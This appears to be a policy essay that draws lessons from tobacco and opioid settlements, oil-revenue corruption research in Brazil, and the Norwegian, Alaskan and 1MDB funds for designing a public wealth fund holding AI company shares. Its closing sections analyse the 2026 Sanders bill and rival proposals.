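In 1998 the largest cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, with payments continuing after that. The states had sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and many politicians promised to spend the money on preventing smoking, but the agreement did not require it. The US Government Accountability Office examined about $53 billion that the states received from 2000 to 2005 and found that they allocated 30 per cent to health care, about 23 per cent to filling budget gaps and 3.5 per cent to tobacco control. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids calculated that states would spend 2.8 per cent of their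 settlement and tobacco tax income on prevention in the 2024 budget year.

Whether this was capture depends on who was meant to receive the money. Taxpayers had paid the smokers' hospital bills, so a state that put the money into its general budget was arguably repaying taxpayers. People who supported the settlement to keep teenagers from smoking got about a thirtieth of what they expected.

Some of the settlement money bypassed the legislatures and paid for a national foundation, now called the Truth Initiative, whose only task was to reduce smoking. Matthew Farrelly and others estimated in 2005 that its advertising explained about 22 per cent of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002. But the largest payments to the foundation were due only while the companies that signed the settlement held more than 99 per cent of the cigarette market. Their share fell below that level, and those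 payments stopped after 2003. A windfall clause has the same weakness if its trigger depends on something that can fall while the harm continues.

The states also gained a financial interest in the companies' survival, since the payments they receive fall when cigarette sales fall. Several had sold bonds backed by future payments and spent the proceeds before sales declined. A government that relied on AI profits could become similarly reluctant to regulate the companies that earn them.

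The lawyers who negotiated the opioid settlements had the tobacco case in mind. In 2022 Johnson & Johnson and three drug distributors settled for up to $26 billion. The agreements require governments to spend at least 85 per cent of the money on addressing the opioid crisis and list many approved uses, a far stronger rule than the tobacco states faced. But compliance is hard to check, because the national agreements require public reports only on money spent for other purposes. KFF Health News, working with researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the charity Shatterproof, examined how governments used more than $6 billion they received in 2022 and 2023. Governments had spent or committed about a third and set aside another third, but the researchers could not trace the rest.

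A government can also follow the rule while defeating its purpose. KFF Health News reported that Scott County, Indiana, used more than $250,000 of its opioid settlement money to pay health and ambulance staff it already employed. That freed the usual salary budget for an ambulance and a reserve fund. The settlement money all went to approved uses, but spending on addiction may not have risen. To detect this, an auditor would need to compare spending before and after the payments, as with Canada's news publishers. A windfall clause that pays governments should require them to maintain their earlier spending.

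### The case for discretion

Strict rules can also direct money to the wrong uses. O'Keefe and colleagues want a distributor to be free to choose what to fund, because nobody in 2020 can know what people will need in 2060. They cite the charity evaluator GiveWell's finding that malaria prevention and deworming did more good per dollar than cash grants, so a clause that allowed only cash grants would help poor people less than it could. Their third distributor is based on development goals that governments set for 2030, three decades before the profits in the report's example would arrive, and they accept that the list of goals would have to change.

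Charities have had to deal with founding purposes that became outdated. The American foundation now called the March of Dimes raised money to fight polio, but by the late 1950s a vaccine had almost achieved that goal, and the foundation turned to birth defects. If its rules had restricted all spending to polio, it would have had hardly any patients to spend its donations on. Similarly, a windfall clause drafted in 2019 might have named lorry drivers as the people AI would put out of work, but by 2026 much of the concern was about office jobs.

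Discretion is safest when it covers how to spend the money but gives the company no say over when the money arrives or who controls it. Trustees could move funds from retraining to health care as needs changed, while the clause fixed the formula, the payment date and a minimum annual payout. A change of purpose could require the consent of a body that neither the company nor the trustees appoint. Discretion is also easier to police if it applies to only part of the money. If a distributor had to send half of each payment to people in equal shares and could choose how to spend the rest, a captured board could misdirect at most half.

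## What oil and mineral revenue shows about public funds

Oil and mineral revenue provides a much larger sample than the tobacco settlements of what governments do with money they did not raise from their own taxpayers. For decades, producing countries and towns have received large sums of this kind, and a few officials have decided how to spend them. A public wealth fund that held AI company shares, or was funded by a levy on a handful of AI firms, would receive its money in much the same way.

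According to *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026), political scientists expect oil income to make governments less accountable. They reason that a government with oil income has less need to tax its citizens, that untaxed citizens have less reason to hold it to account, and that officials can use the money to buy support. An AI company can move its profits abroad but an oilfield cannot be moved, so oil is a better guide to what happens after a government receives the money than to how much it could collect from AI.

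### Missing money in Brazil

Brazil's offshore oil allows an unusually clean test of how oil revenue affects towns. Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, pays close to 10 per cent of the value of its output in royalties, and about 30 per cent of those royalties go to municipalities. A town's share depends largely on how much of an oilfield lies off its stretch of coast. The rigs are many miles offshore and get their supplies from a few large ports, so the oil affects most of these towns only through the municipal budget.

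Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?*, compared 31 coastal areas that had offshore oil with 156 that had none. They used 1970 boundaries, which predate nearly all the offshore discoveries, because many municipalities had since split, perhaps partly to gain money. After allowing for location, the two groups had similar schooling, literacy and housing in 1970.

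The oil raised municipal revenue by about 3 cents for each real of output. Higher levels of government did not reduce their transfers in response, and the municipalities did not cut taxes. They reported spending more on almost everything, but census data and administrative records showed few results from that spending.

| Budget heading | Reported spending from each extra real | What the records showed |
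|---|---|---|
| Housing and urban development | 18 cents | More rubbish collection, but no detectable gain in housing value, electricity, water or sewerage, and more people in favelas (informal settlements) |
| Education | 14 cents | No gain in 2000. By 2005, about three more teachers and two more classrooms for each million reais |
| Transport | 13 cents | Fewer kilometres of paved municipal road |
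| Health | 10 cents | No significant gain in hospitals or clinics |
| Payments to households | 5 cents | No rise in the welfare payments that households received |

Average household income did not rise detectably either. The poorest fifth of households gained about ten cents for each extra real of revenue per resident. Caselli and Michaels point out that if the municipality had divided the money equally, every group's income would have risen by one real.

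They found evidence against several innocent explanations. Roads and clinics take time to build, but a municipality can hire teachers or send welfare payments quickly, and the roads were no better five years later. State and federal agencies might have withdrawn their own services, but the figures for teachers, clinics and roads counted only what the municipality provided. New residents might have diluted the benefits, but the population did not grow faster in the oil towns.

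Caselli and Michaels concluded that mayors and their associates had probably diverted most of the money to themselves and to winning elections, though their evidence for this is circumstantial. In 2008 senior officials in Campos dos Goytacazes, the largest producer, were accused of diverting the equivalent of $140 million. Residents were poorly placed to notice. In a local survey in 2004, 66 per cent underestimated the town's monthly oil income and 15 per cent overestimated it.

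The exact size of the shortfall is uncertain because much of the variation comes from the two areas with the most oil. Without them, the estimates change little but become far less precise. The main conclusions held when Caselli and Michaels added areas with onshore oil.

### Larger budgets and the people who seek office

Brazil's federal government also sends money to municipalities under a formula based on population brackets. A town that passes 10,189 residents moves up a bracket, and its entitlement grows by a third. Towns just above and just below that threshold should otherwise be alike, so any sharp difference between them probably comes from the money.

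*The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2012; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2013) used seven such thresholds. It drew on 1,202 audits from a programme in which, from 2003, federal auditors chose municipalities by lottery and examined how they used federal money. Irregularities appeared in 79 per cent of the administrations, and serious ones, such as rigged bids and inflated invoices, in 46 per cent.

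A 10 per cent rise in transfers increased the proportion of administrations with serious irregularities by 7.3 percentage points. It also raised the share of audited money tied to those irregularities by 0.88 points, from an average of about 2.1 per cent. Most of the audited money therefore still had no link to serious corruption. However, these audits catch fraud better than waste, so a town could pass one after building an unneeded clinic.

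Brollo and colleagues' explanation is that voters see schools and clinics but not theft, so they judge a mayor's competence by the services. If a mayor steals R$200,000 from a budget of R$2 million, services shrink by a tenth and the mayor looks incompetent. The same theft from a budget of R$4 million shrinks services by a twentieth and loses the mayor fewer votes. A larger budget therefore makes office more attractive to people who want it for the money, and these weaker challengers make the sitting mayor safer.

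The results fitted this account. In 2,877 elections in which the mayor sought re-election, a 10 per cent increase in transfers reduced the proportion of challengers with a degree by 2.7 percentage points and raised the mayor's chance of winning by 4 points. Mayors whose corruption became public before an election were less likely to keep office, but this effect was smaller where transfers were larger.

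Other researchers have confirmed some of these findings and contradicted others. Jiang (2024), in *The Political Resource Curse Redux*, reanalysed the smaller, audited sample and again found that extra transfers increased serious corruption. The effects on challengers' education and on re-election disappeared, though a sample of that size could easily miss them. Jiang also compared towns that had received more than the formula allowed with those that had not, and found less corruption where the excess was larger. That result deserves little weight because the excess did not follow the population rule, so federal officials may have favoured well-run towns when allocating it, as Jiang acknowledges.

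Katovich's *Winning and Losing the Resource Lottery* found that announcements of oil discoveries in Brazil drew less-educated candidates into local politics, but *Does Oil Make Leaders Unaccountable?*, which also studied Brazilian oil, did not find that the pool of candidates had worsened. The claim that windfalls attract worse politicians is therefore less secure than the claim that they increase corruption.

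Katovich's results on public services support the idea that money went missing. Towns where the expected oil arrived spent much more but did not improve services or stimulate the local economy. Towns where companies announced a discovery that never produced the expected money did worse, with long-term declines in revenue, investment and public services. A government that promises a dividend from AI profits years before they exist could create a similar problem if officials plan around income that fails to appear.

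### When extra money helped

Litschig and Morrison (2013), in *The Impact of Intergovernmental Transfers on Education Outcomes and Poverty Reduction*, found much more hopeful results using the same kind of population thresholds. Transfers in the 1980s raised local spending per person by about 20 per cent over four years. Schooling rose by about 7 per cent, literacy rose by about 4 percentage points, and poverty fell by about 4 percentage points.

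Their findings are compatible with those of Brollo and colleagues, since a town can lose more money to corruption and still teach more children to read. They are harder to reconcile with the results on oil royalties. Caselli and Michaels suggest that voters find royalties harder to estimate than other income, so officials can hide more of the money. In their data, ordinary municipal revenue was associated with larger gains in education, health and income than oil money was, although richer towns may have had both more revenue and better services. If voter ignorance is the cause, a government could reduce the loss by publishing each payment where residents will see it.

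Bhavnani and colleagues tested whether local institutions explain the difference. They followed 939 municipalities through four elections from 2000 to 2012 and measured institutional strength by local taxes as a share of the local economy before most of the money arrived. A large rise in royalties (one standard deviation) increased the mayor's chance of re-election by about 6.5 percentage points where tax collection was weak, but had no detectable effect where it was strong. Mayors in municipalities with weak tax collection also hired more staff and spent more on administration and on their campaigns.

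Tax collection is a rough measure of whether anyone can restrain a mayor, and it may partly reflect wealth, so the researchers also counted the local councils through which residents oversee schools, public security and planning. Royalties improved mayors' chances of re-election less in towns with more councils, but the researchers caution that some councils may have formed after the money arrived. A higher re-election rate does not prove theft, since voters may reward a mayor who spends well.

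According to Bhavnani and colleagues, Brazilian federal law has since 2013 required municipalities to spend oil royalties on education and health. Earmarking cannot guarantee value for money. In August 2025, Inside Climate News' *‘Where’s the Money Going?’* reported that Presidente Kennedy, a town with record oil revenue per resident, still had poor infrastructure. The rule might have improved the town's schools, so the example shows only that the money had not paid for everything the town lacked.

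### Oil income and secret bank accounts

Brazil is a democracy, and its federal auditors publish what they find. Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues (2017), in *Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth*, looked at countries where rulers face fewer checks. They obtained confidential records of foreign deposits in 43 financial centres from 1977 to 2010 from the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. They classed 17 of these centres, including Switzerland, Singapore and the Cayman Islands, as havens because of their secrecy and asset protection.

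Rulers can choose how much oil to pump but have little control over the world price. The study therefore used price changes to isolate unexpected income, and compared oil-rich countries with oil-poor ones under similar regimes. When the price doubled, haven deposits from oil-rich autocracies grew by 22 per cent, or almost 1.5 per cent of those countries' national income. Since the doubling raised their national income by about 10 per cent, roughly 15 per cent of the gain went into secret accounts. Haven deposits from oil-rich countries that were not autocracies showed no such effect.

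Bank records do not show who owned the deposits. A private oil trader or a tax-evading family could account for some of the money. The researchers think these explanations much less likely, partly because deposits from autocracies rose in the months before elections, when rulers risked losing power, with larger increases from those that produced oil. They found no comparable rise when the prices of farm goods and other commodities outside government control went up.

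The 15 per cent figure could be too low. Bank deposits make up only about a quarter of the wealth in havens, with shares and bonds making up much of the rest. The main estimate also excludes accounts in the name of shell companies registered in other havens, which corrupt officials often use. The other 85 per cent may not have reached citizens either, because rulers can spend it at home on patronage or the security forces.

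### Three gates: deposit, investment and withdrawal

The rules of a public wealth fund can take some of these decisions away from current officials by setting what the state must pay in, who chooses the investments, and who may take money out. Norway and Alaska have lasting funds that receive oil money, but 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment company founded in 2009, lost billions to theft.

| Gate | Norway | Alaska | 1MDB |
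|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | All the state's net income from petroleum | At least 25% of royalties and similar mineral income | No fixed source; mostly borrowed money |
| Investment | A unit of the central bank, within limits set by the finance ministry | A state corporation whose trustees the governor appoints | Managers who needed the prime minister's approval for major decisions |
| Withdrawal | Parliament, which follows a guideline of about 3% a year | Principal: nobody, unless voters change the constitution. Earnings: the legislature | No effective limit |

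#### Norway

Norway created its oil fund by law in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996. At the end of 2025 the fund held more than 20 trillion kroner (about $2 trillion, or over $350,000 per resident). Residents receive no dividend, but they benefit through the national budget, which pays for schools, hospitals and pensions.

The fund invests only abroad and may not hold more than 10 per cent of the voting shares in any listed company. Economists recommend foreign investment partly to avoid "Dutch disease", in which oil income drives up the exchange rate and hurts other exporters. Investing only abroad also prevents a minister from using the fund to rescue a shipyard in a marginal constituency. A fund that held American AI companies for Americans, as the Sanders bill proposes, would lack this protection.

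The Norwegian fund mostly buys small stakes in thousands of companies, which keeps annual costs at around 0.04 per cent of its assets. If it earns 4 per cent a year after inflation, managers and their suppliers take about a hundredth of the return. A fund that paid 1 per cent a year for more active management would lose a quarter of that return unless its managers beat the market.

The legal limit on withdrawals from Norway's oil fund is weak. Since 2001, governments have followed a guideline that they should spend, over time, only the fund's expected return after inflation. They first estimated this return at 4 per cent a year and lowered the estimate to 3 per cent in 2017. Parliament can exceed the guideline by an ordinary vote, as it did during the pandemic in 2020, but it has broadly kept to the limit because the main parties agree on it.

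#### Alaska

Alaskans voted in 1976 to put their Permanent Fund in the state constitution. The state must deposit at least a quarter of its mineral royalties, and the legislature cannot spend the principal. Changing these rules requires two-thirds of each legislative chamber and a majority of voters. In 2025 the fund held more than $80 billion. But the constitution does not require the state to adjust the principal for inflation, and legislators have skipped the adjustment in some years. At 3 per cent inflation, an unadjusted dollar loses about a quarter of its value in a decade.

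The dividend has no constitutional protection. A 1982 law sets it at roughly half of the fund's average yearly earnings, divided equally among residents who apply. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 per cent of voters opposed letting the government spend some of the fund's earnings.

In 2016, after a fall in the oil price left Alaska with a deficit of more than $3 billion, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend. Each recipient got $1,022 instead of about $2,052. A senator and two former senators sued and lost. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court held that, regardless of the formula, the legislature must approve the dividend every year like any other spending, and the governor may veto it.

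Legislators have argued over the amount every year since. A 2018 law limits the total they can draw to about 5 per cent of the fund's average value, so the dividend and public services must now be paid from the same limited sum. Mike Dunleavy was elected governor that year after promising full dividends, and in 2019 he vetoed more than $400 million of other spending, including a large part of the state university's budget. The legislature still refused to pay the full amount. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, a year of high oil prices, and $1,000 in 2025, the same number of dollars as in 1982.

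Whether the 2016 cut was capture depends on the fund's purpose. The withheld money paid for public services that residents use, so someone who sees the fund as a reserve for the state can call the cut proper budgeting. But the cut worked like a flat tax of about $1,030 on every resident. A family of four with an income of $30,000 lost about 14 per cent of it, while one with an income of $200,000 lost about 2 per cent. Alaska has no state income tax, and an income tax that raised the same sum would have taken more from the richer family and something from the many non-residents who work in the state.

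Alaskans knew exactly what they had lost, unlike the residents of Campos dos Goytacazes, and the loss was large enough for many to care. But a governor could still cut the dividend alone, whereas spending the fund's principal requires voters' approval. A designer who wants a dividend to last therefore has to protect the payment as well as the fund. However, a rigid guarantee would have forced the state to find the $3 billion by cutting services or raising taxes during a recession.

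#### 1MDB

1MDB had a mandate from the Malaysian government to promote development but no steady income, and it borrowed most of its money. Najib Razak was prime minister, finance minister and chair of 1MDB's board of advisers, and the company's constitution required his written approval for major decisions.

The US Department of Justice alleged that officials and their associates had stolen more than $4.5 billion from 1MDB. In the first large deal, in 2009, 1MDB was supposed to put $1 billion into a joint venture with an oil company. According to the department, $700 million went instead to an account controlled by Jho Low, a financier with no official post at 1MDB. Goldman Sachs earned about $600 million for arranging $6.5 billion of bonds, a fee of roughly 9 per cent, which was far above normal.

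About $681 million reached Najib's personal bank accounts in 2013. He said it was a gift from the Saudi royal family. In 2015, while he was under investigation, he replaced the attorney general. The government also classified the auditor general's report on 1MDB as an official secret. The investigation resumed only after his coalition lost the 2018 election, its first defeat since independence. A court convicted him in 2020 over money from a former 1MDB subsidiary.

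### The rules or the state behind them

Norway's success might owe less to the design of its fund than to conditions in the country before the oil arrived. Bhavnani and colleagues cite the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who argued in 1997 that Norway already had a capable civil service and settled routines for resolving political disputes. It was also rich enough not to need the money urgently. These advantages would explain why a mere guideline has held. A country without them could copy the Norwegian law and get a different result.

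The Brazilian towns support the same conclusion. All of them received royalties under one national formula, but the money helped mayors stay in office only where local institutions were weak.

Rules affect how much places with similar institutions save. Alberta, a rich Canadian province, created an oil fund in 1976, the same year as Alaska's vote. It promised to deposit 30 per cent of its resource revenue, more than Alaska had promised, but in an ordinary law rather than a constitution. The province halved the share in the early 1980s and stopped regular deposits in 1987. In 2025 the fund held around C$30 billion, well under half of Alaska's, although Alberta is by far the larger producer. Alaska also paid in more than its constitution required in some years, so the constitutional rule does not fully explain its lead.

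While Malaysia's 1MDB was losing billions, the country's Employees Provident Fund, a compulsory retirement scheme, kept paying its members about 6 per cent a year. Each member has a named account and a yearly statement, so members would have noticed a missing balance. 1MDB had no individual beneficiaries who could check what they were due. The retirement fund also had a professional staff and decades of practice, so the accounts do not fully explain the difference.

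Strict rules on resource revenue have failed where the government could drop them with little consequence. Chad, one of the world's poorest countries, needed the World Bank's support for an oil pipeline in the late 1990s. In return, it passed a law in 1999 that reserved 10 per cent of its direct oil income for future generations, directed most of the rest to health, education and other priorities, and gave civil society groups seats on an oversight committee. The oil began to flow in 2003. By January 2006, Chad had abolished the fund for future generations and added security to the list of priorities. The World Bank suspended its loans, but oil prices were high and Chad no longer depended on the Bank's money. In 2008 Chad repaid its pipeline loans early, and the Bank withdrew.

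Chad's government had some reason to want the money at once, since rebels were attacking it and its people were poor. Saving for future generations is harder to defend when children lack clinics today. But the case undermines the hope that a government or company will keep a promise merely because it made the promise early. Chad signed before the money came, as AI companies would under a windfall clause, but it kept its promise only while it needed something from the World Bank.

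## Designing a public fund that holds AI company shares

Oil that their governments already owned paid for the Norwegian and Alaskan funds, but a public fund for AI would first have to obtain shares in private companies. In 2026, AI companies and American politicians of both parties suggested ways to do this, from a compulsory transfer of half the companies' stock to voluntary gifts.

### The proposals of 2026

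Senator Bernie Sanders asked for the largest public stake. When he introduced his bill on 18 June, he argued that the public should own half of AI companies because they built their products on humanity's collective knowledge. He had no co-sponsors at the time (Munis 2026, *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*). Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Norway and Alaska saved income from resources their governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

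OpenAI had already suggested a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders that the public should own equity in AI companies but that he could not support a 50 per cent stake. In July the Financial Times reported that Altman was suggesting 5 per cent from each leading company (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

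Anthropic's position is less clear. The findings in Sanders's bill list it as a supporter of a sovereign wealth fund, but Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that it was not taking part in the plan for companies to donate shares. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that taxes on relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax could pay for long-term income support. In October the company committed 5 per cent of its shares to a fund that it owns. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) adds that the board may contribute another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Five additions would bring the total to 15 per cent, but the board could decline all of them.

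President Trump called for a national wealth fund in a February 2025 executive order that did not mention AI. On 5 June 2026 he said AI companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the public. His administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but there was no legal mechanism for doing the same with AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Munis cites a report that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favoured a fund, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, preferred to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the tax-advantaged investment accounts for children that launched on 4 July.

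Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, was the architect of Trump Accounts (Gerber, 2026, *Hoosier native Brad Gerstner is the architect of Trump Accounts*). His approach relies on voluntary gifts. In July he predicted more than $100 billion in private commitments within a year (Bennett, 2026, *Corporate America backs Trump Accounts as investor Brad Gerstner predicts $100B*).

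Trump Accounts have made the most progress since the summer. Treasury rules that took effect on 30 September let charities and governments put donated shares into them (Lake, 2026, *Gwynne Shotwell’s $300 million SpaceX pledge to Trump Accounts*). On 25 November SpaceX pledged one share to every active account, and Elon Musk promised to match the gift from his own holdings (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts*).

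The British Labour MP Liam Byrne has proposed a National AI Dividend Fund. A British fund could not easily copy Sanders's method, because most of the largest AI developers are American companies and Parliament cannot order them to issue shares. The fund would have to buy shares, negotiate for them (perhaps in return for land and electricity for data centres) or be funded by taxes that the companies pay in Britain.

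### How the Sanders bill would work

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* sets out the mechanism:

1. A company qualifies if it takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or AI services. "AI services" means developing or selling models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations.
2. Within 90 days, the company separates its AI business from everything else it does.
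3. It issues new shares to the Treasury until the government holds half of all its shares.
4. Whenever it issues more shares, including to employees, it gives the fund an equal number.
5. A seven-member body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, manages the fund, votes its shares and places representatives on company boards.
6. Each year Congress may spend 5 per cent of the fund's average market value, less running costs.

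Companies would have to meet the tax with newly created shares, not existing ones. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the centre-right American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 more. Because the new shares bring in no money, each old one would be worth about half as much. A household with $10,000 of these companies' shares in its retirement savings would lose about $5,000, or roughly five years of the promised payments to one person. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI would also halve, moving money from a charity that is supposed to benefit humanity to a fund for Americans.

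The fund would receive half of each class of shares, including any founders' shares with extra votes. With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority. To pass one, it would need at least one private shareholder to vote with it, or a few not to vote.

Alphabet would have 90 days to split its AI operations from Google's search and advertising, which would be difficult because AI now runs much of both. A company that paid too little tax would owe a 60 per cent stake instead of 50 per cent. A company that moved its headquarters abroad would usually still owe the tax if its managers stayed in the United States.

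### From $7 trillion to $1,000

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, bases its estimate of the promised cheque on a 5 per cent payout from the fund. That is $350 billion, or $1,023 each for about 342 million Americans. Cheques of that size would leave none of the payout for the health care, education and housing that the bill also lists as uses.

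If half of the companies' stock is worth $7 trillion, half of OpenAI, which was valued at about $850 billion in June, would supply only 6 per cent of the fund. Most of the rest would have to come from chipmakers, data-centre owners and the AI businesses of large technology companies. The $7 trillion estimate also depends on investors valuing these companies as highly after the government took half the votes.

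The payout depends on share prices and, because Sanders does not want the fund to sell its shares, on the dividends that companies pay.

| Case | Value of the fund | Money available in a year | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,023 |
| Share prices halve | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $512 |
| Prices hold, but companies pay dividends of only 1% | $7 trillion | $70 billion | $205 |
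| Prices halve and dividends are 1% | $3.5 trillion | $35 billion | $102 |

Sanders's office points out that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but a family of four that had come to rely on $4,092 a year would lose half of it.

The bill averages the fund's month-end values within a single year, so it would spread a fall in prices over a few months at most. If prices halved midway through the year, the payment would drop to about $770 that year and $510 the next. With a five-year average, it would fall by about $100 a year for five years, giving families and Congress time to adjust.

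### When companies pay little or no dividend

Under the bill, payouts cannot force the fund to sell shares. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, Sanders told reporters that the money would come from shareholder dividends but acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit.

Private shareholders would own the other half of each company, so the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. All the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. A company can pay 5 per cent of its market value out of profit only if that value is no more than 20 times its yearly profit. Fast-growing companies usually trade at higher multiples, and loss-making ones have no profit to pay out.

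Companies could also return cash by buying back their own shares. The private owners who sold would get money, while the fund would get only a larger percentage of the company.

There are three ways to fill the gap. The commission could use its votes to demand higher dividends, which would leave the companies less to invest. Congress could borrow the money, but then the cheque would come from ordinary government debt, which would grow by $280 billion a year with dividends at 1 per cent. Or the fund could sell 4 per cent of its shares each year, which would reduce the public's stake from half to about a third in ten years. The sales would also end the commission's power to block decisions.

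A scheme that paid out only the dividends it received would avoid all these problems, but the promised payment would have to be closer to $200 than $1,000.

### Commissioners and the president

The president would nominate the commissioners and the Senate would confirm them. The Senate majority leader would list the candidates for four seats, including the chair, and the Speaker of the House would list those for the other three. Five seats would be for people who know about or represent labour, large funds, AI, privacy and security. Commissioners would serve five years, and no more than four could belong to one party. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

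These rules give the commission much more independence than the managers of 1MDB had, but they leave gaps. If one party held the presidency and both chambers, its leaders would write every list and could put only one name on a list. The limit of four would not stop a president from choosing three independents who agreed with the other four. All seven terms would also begin and end at about the same time, so one president could replace nearly the whole commission at once.

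The protection against dismissal may not hold either. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar rule for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In May 2025 it let President Trump keep dismissed members of two independent boards out of office while their lawsuits continued.

Sanders says that commissioners' decisions would be "accountable to the public, which we do not have right now". A few executives now decide how fast AI develops, and voters cannot remove any of them. But a president who controlled the commission could put pressure on a company from inside its boardroom and from outside, for example by ordering a federal investigation, which an executive cannot do to a rival. Staggered terms would make such pressure harder, as would giving the minority leaders lists of their own.

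### Congress and the annual payout

Sanders's bill does not guarantee that the public will receive money, although his office describes it as a guarantee that AI's gains will improve everyone's life. Under its wording, money is "authorized to be appropriated", which means that Congress must pass another law each year to spend it. If Congress passed none, the public would own half the AI industry but receive nothing. Alaska's dividend became vulnerable in the same way after the state's supreme court ruled that legislators had to approve it every year.

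Congress could also spend the whole $350 billion on health care and cut the existing health budget by the same amount, much as Scott County, Indiana, used opioid money to free up money in its own budget. The savings could pay for a tax cut for people who already have good insurance.

Supporters can reply that Congress ought to have this freedom. A payment of $1,023 does little for someone who needs a $50,000 operation, and a recession or a war may create needs that nobody foresaw in 2026. Representatives who redirect the money can also be voted out, unlike the directors of a company foundation. These are good reasons to let Congress change the payout, but not to make it lapse whenever legislators fail to agree. A permanent appropriation, like the one that pays Social Security pensions, would keep the payments going until Congress passed a law to stop them.

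### Fees, contracts and board seats

At first the fund would not need managers to pick stocks, because the law would specify which shares it held. This would leave less room for the kind of favouritism in purchases that ruined 1MDB. The fund would invest spare cash in US government bonds under the usual rules for federal trust funds.

Running costs would come out of the payout. If they were 0.04 per cent of the fund's assets, as in Norway's fund, they would reduce each person's yearly payment by about $8. At 1 per cent, they would reduce it by $205, or a fifth. The bill allows "reasonable" costs without setting a limit, but it caps staff pay at a senior official's salary, roughly $185,000 a year, which is low for people overseeing $7 trillion. This could lead the commission to rely more on outside law firms, consultants and asset managers, whose fees the cap may not cover.

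More money could be diverted inside the companies, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars on buildings, chips and electricity. The American Action Forum fears that suppliers would start to win contracts through their relationship with the White House. Under the bill, a commissioner could not own shares in an AI company, have worked for one in the previous two years or join one for five years afterwards. These rules do not cover the representatives whom the commission would send to company boards, and the bill does not settle whether they could keep the fees and shares that companies usually give their directors.

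Supporters can argue that the other directors would guard against favouritism, because private shareholders would still own half of each company and would have good reason to object if it overpaid a politician's friend for a data centre. The commission would also have to publish its votes every quarter, but those votes would not show how a board representative helped to choose a supplier, so the conflict-of-interest rules should cover representatives too.

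### A government that gains when AI shares rise

The federal government buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can sue them. DeHaven argues that it cannot stay neutral if it also owns part of them. Suppose a proposed safety rule would lower the value of AI companies by 10 per cent. The fund would lose $700 billion, and the payout would fall by $35 billion a year, or about $100 per person. The companies could oppose the rule by telling voters how much it would reduce their payouts.

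The government already has a financial interest in AI companies' profits, though a milder one than a fund holding their shares would create, because it takes 21 per cent of company profits in tax. But households do not currently receive payments that fall when a regulator is strict.

A small stake could suit the companies better than a large one. At June's valuation, 5 per cent of OpenAI was worth $42.5 billion. A 5 per cent annual payout on that would be about $2.1 billion, or $6 per American, and the government would have too few votes to block the company's decisions. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A small stake would provide that insurance at little cost. But hardly any voter would defend a company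 for $6, so the risk of capture lies more with officials who want to announce that their fund has had a good year.

Sanders's answer is to give the public enough control "to stand up and say no" to harmful developments. He would require the commission to promote public safety and workers' welfare as well as the companies' solvency. The government's representatives could put those goals ahead of profit without fear of a shareholder lawsuit, but it is uncertain whether they would do so if it reduced everyone's cheque. The bill also forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company, but Congress could still use other money, and would have a stronger motive to do so if the public owned half the company.

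Owning half of every competitor creates another conflict. If OpenAI cut its prices and took customers from Anthropic, the fund's gain on OpenAI would roughly cancel its loss on Anthropic, and lower prices would reduce its total income. Its representatives would therefore have a reason to discourage price cuts, even though the people who receive the payout also pay the prices. The bill prohibits the commission from coordinating competitors, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when every representative has the same goals.

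### Four alternatives

Each alternative protects the money better at some points than the Sanders fund does, and worse at others.

| Design | What the president's appointees control | What a later Congress can do | Fees and purchases | Government's interest in AI share prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders fund | Half the votes in each large AI company | Redirect the payout, or fail to approve it | No share purchases at first; no fixed limit on costs | Strong |
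| Fund with non-voting shares | The fund's accounts and any sales | The same | The same | Strong |
| Index fund | Little, if the law names the index | The same | Very low fees; the index decides purchases | Weak |
| Individual accounts | Rules for the accounts and approval of share gifts | Tax the accounts or change the rules, but not easily take the money | Low percentage fees, but millions of small balances | Strong among the families who hold shares |
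| Ordinary tax | Nothing new | Spend the money on anything | None beyond the cost of collection | Weak, through tax on profits |

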